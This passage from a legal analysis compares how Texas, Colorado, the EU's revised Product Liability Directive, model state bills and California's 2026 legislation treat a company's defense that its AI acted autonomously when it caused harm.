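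A Texas company can therefore argue that nobody at the company wanted its AI to do what it did. If true, that is a good defense to most accusations under the Act, because it means the company lacked intent.

An injured Texan can still bring an ordinary negligence suit, and the company may try the autonomy defense there. Texas judges sometimes instruct juries on "new and independent cause", the state's version of superseding cause. The instruction refers to the act of a "separate and independent agency", and a company's lawyers might argue that an AI agent fits those words. But they would also have to show that the agent's act was not reasonably foreseeable, so the argument would probably fail in Texas for the same reasons as in California.

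**Colorado** replaced its earlier AI law in 2026 with one that applies when an automated system materially influences an important decision about a person, such as hiring. In discrimination suits over these decisions, developers and deployers are each responsible in proportion to their fault, as Nguyen and colleagues explain. An applicant rejected by hiring software would still have to prove discrimination under state law.

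Colorado's rule governs how fault is divided, which California left to general tort law. Only a developer or a deployer can be assigned a share, so there is no obvious way to assign one to the AI system. The applicant might still not be paid in full, because Colorado's general tort statute usually makes each defendant pay only its own share. If courts apply the same principle here and the software company goes bankrupt, the applicant would lose that company's share.

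### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, whose application to software was disputed. The revised directive expressly covers software, including AI, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

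The nearest equivalent to section 1714.46 in the EU's Product Liability Directive is recital 32, one of the explanatory statements that guide courts in interpreting the directive. Under that recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes. The binding text supports this by requiring courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates also cannot escape liability merely because the defect appeared after the sale.

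The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. If the case is too technically complex for her to reasonably do so, she need only show that a defect or the causal link is likely, and the court will presume it unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption. The court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. Section 1714.46 gives California plaintiffs no comparable help.

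Manufacturers keep one defense that resembles the autonomy defense. They can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the best scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit or abolish this defense. XYZ Corp. might use it for the software that mistook sunlight on wet plastic for an open ramp, but proving that nobody could have discovered the defect is harder than showing that its own tests were careful.

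The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover defamation, discrimination or purely financial loss, so neither Shambaugh nor Heyneman could have relied on it. It is aimed at manufacturers, importers and sellers, so a grocer that only used a delivery robot would normally face a negligence claim under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

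### Bills that resemble AB 316

It is unclear whether any other state has enacted a copy of AB 316, but some proposals go further. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a summary of a model bill for states. Under the bill, it is never a defense that a model "acted on its own", acted unexpectedly or appeared to have intent.

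The ban on arguing that the model acted unexpectedly comes close to the broad reading of section 1714.46 that subdivision (c) rules out. The ban makes more sense in the model bill because foreseeability would matter much less there. That bill would hold developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, but would not make deployers or end users liable. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute would classify such models as products under state product liability law, even though they are intangible and can learn.

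Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and assign responsibility for the harm they cause to the people and companies behind them. AI systems already lack legal personhood in California, and denying it would not by itself stop a company from arguing that an AI's act was a superseding cause.

### California's 2026 session

Section 1714.46 appears to have come through California's 2026 legislative session without amendment. Legislators did pass new rules that affect AI lawsuits.

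SB 1119, known as "Adam's Law", requires companies that run companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). Newsom signed it on 10 September. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). The family would be able to point to a specific breach, such as a missing risk assessment, instead of having to persuade a jury that a careful company would have done one. Section 1714.46 should stop the company from arguing in such a suit that the chatbot acted on its own.

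SB 813, which began as a proposal to protect certified AI models from liability, also became law. WilmerHale describes it as part of a state framework for independent AI audits. Audit results, like a company's own test records, could help either side in a lawsuit.

AB 2575 is the bill most similar to AB 316. It concerns AI systems that help doctors and nurses decide on diagnosis and treatment. The bill would protect a health worker's choice whether to override the system. If the system's output harmed a patient, the system's developer or deployer could not use that choice as a defense. The Legislature passed the bill, and it was awaiting Newsom's decision in mid-September, according to Tobey and colleagues.

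Suppose a hospital's AI recommends the wrong dose and a nurse follows it. Section 1714.46 stops the hospital and the developer from blaming the AI, but subdivision (c) lets the developer blame the nurse for not noticing the error. AB 2575 would take away that argument too. AB 316 left it available and may have made companies slightly more likely to use it, since a company that can't blame its AI has more reason to blame the person who relied on it.
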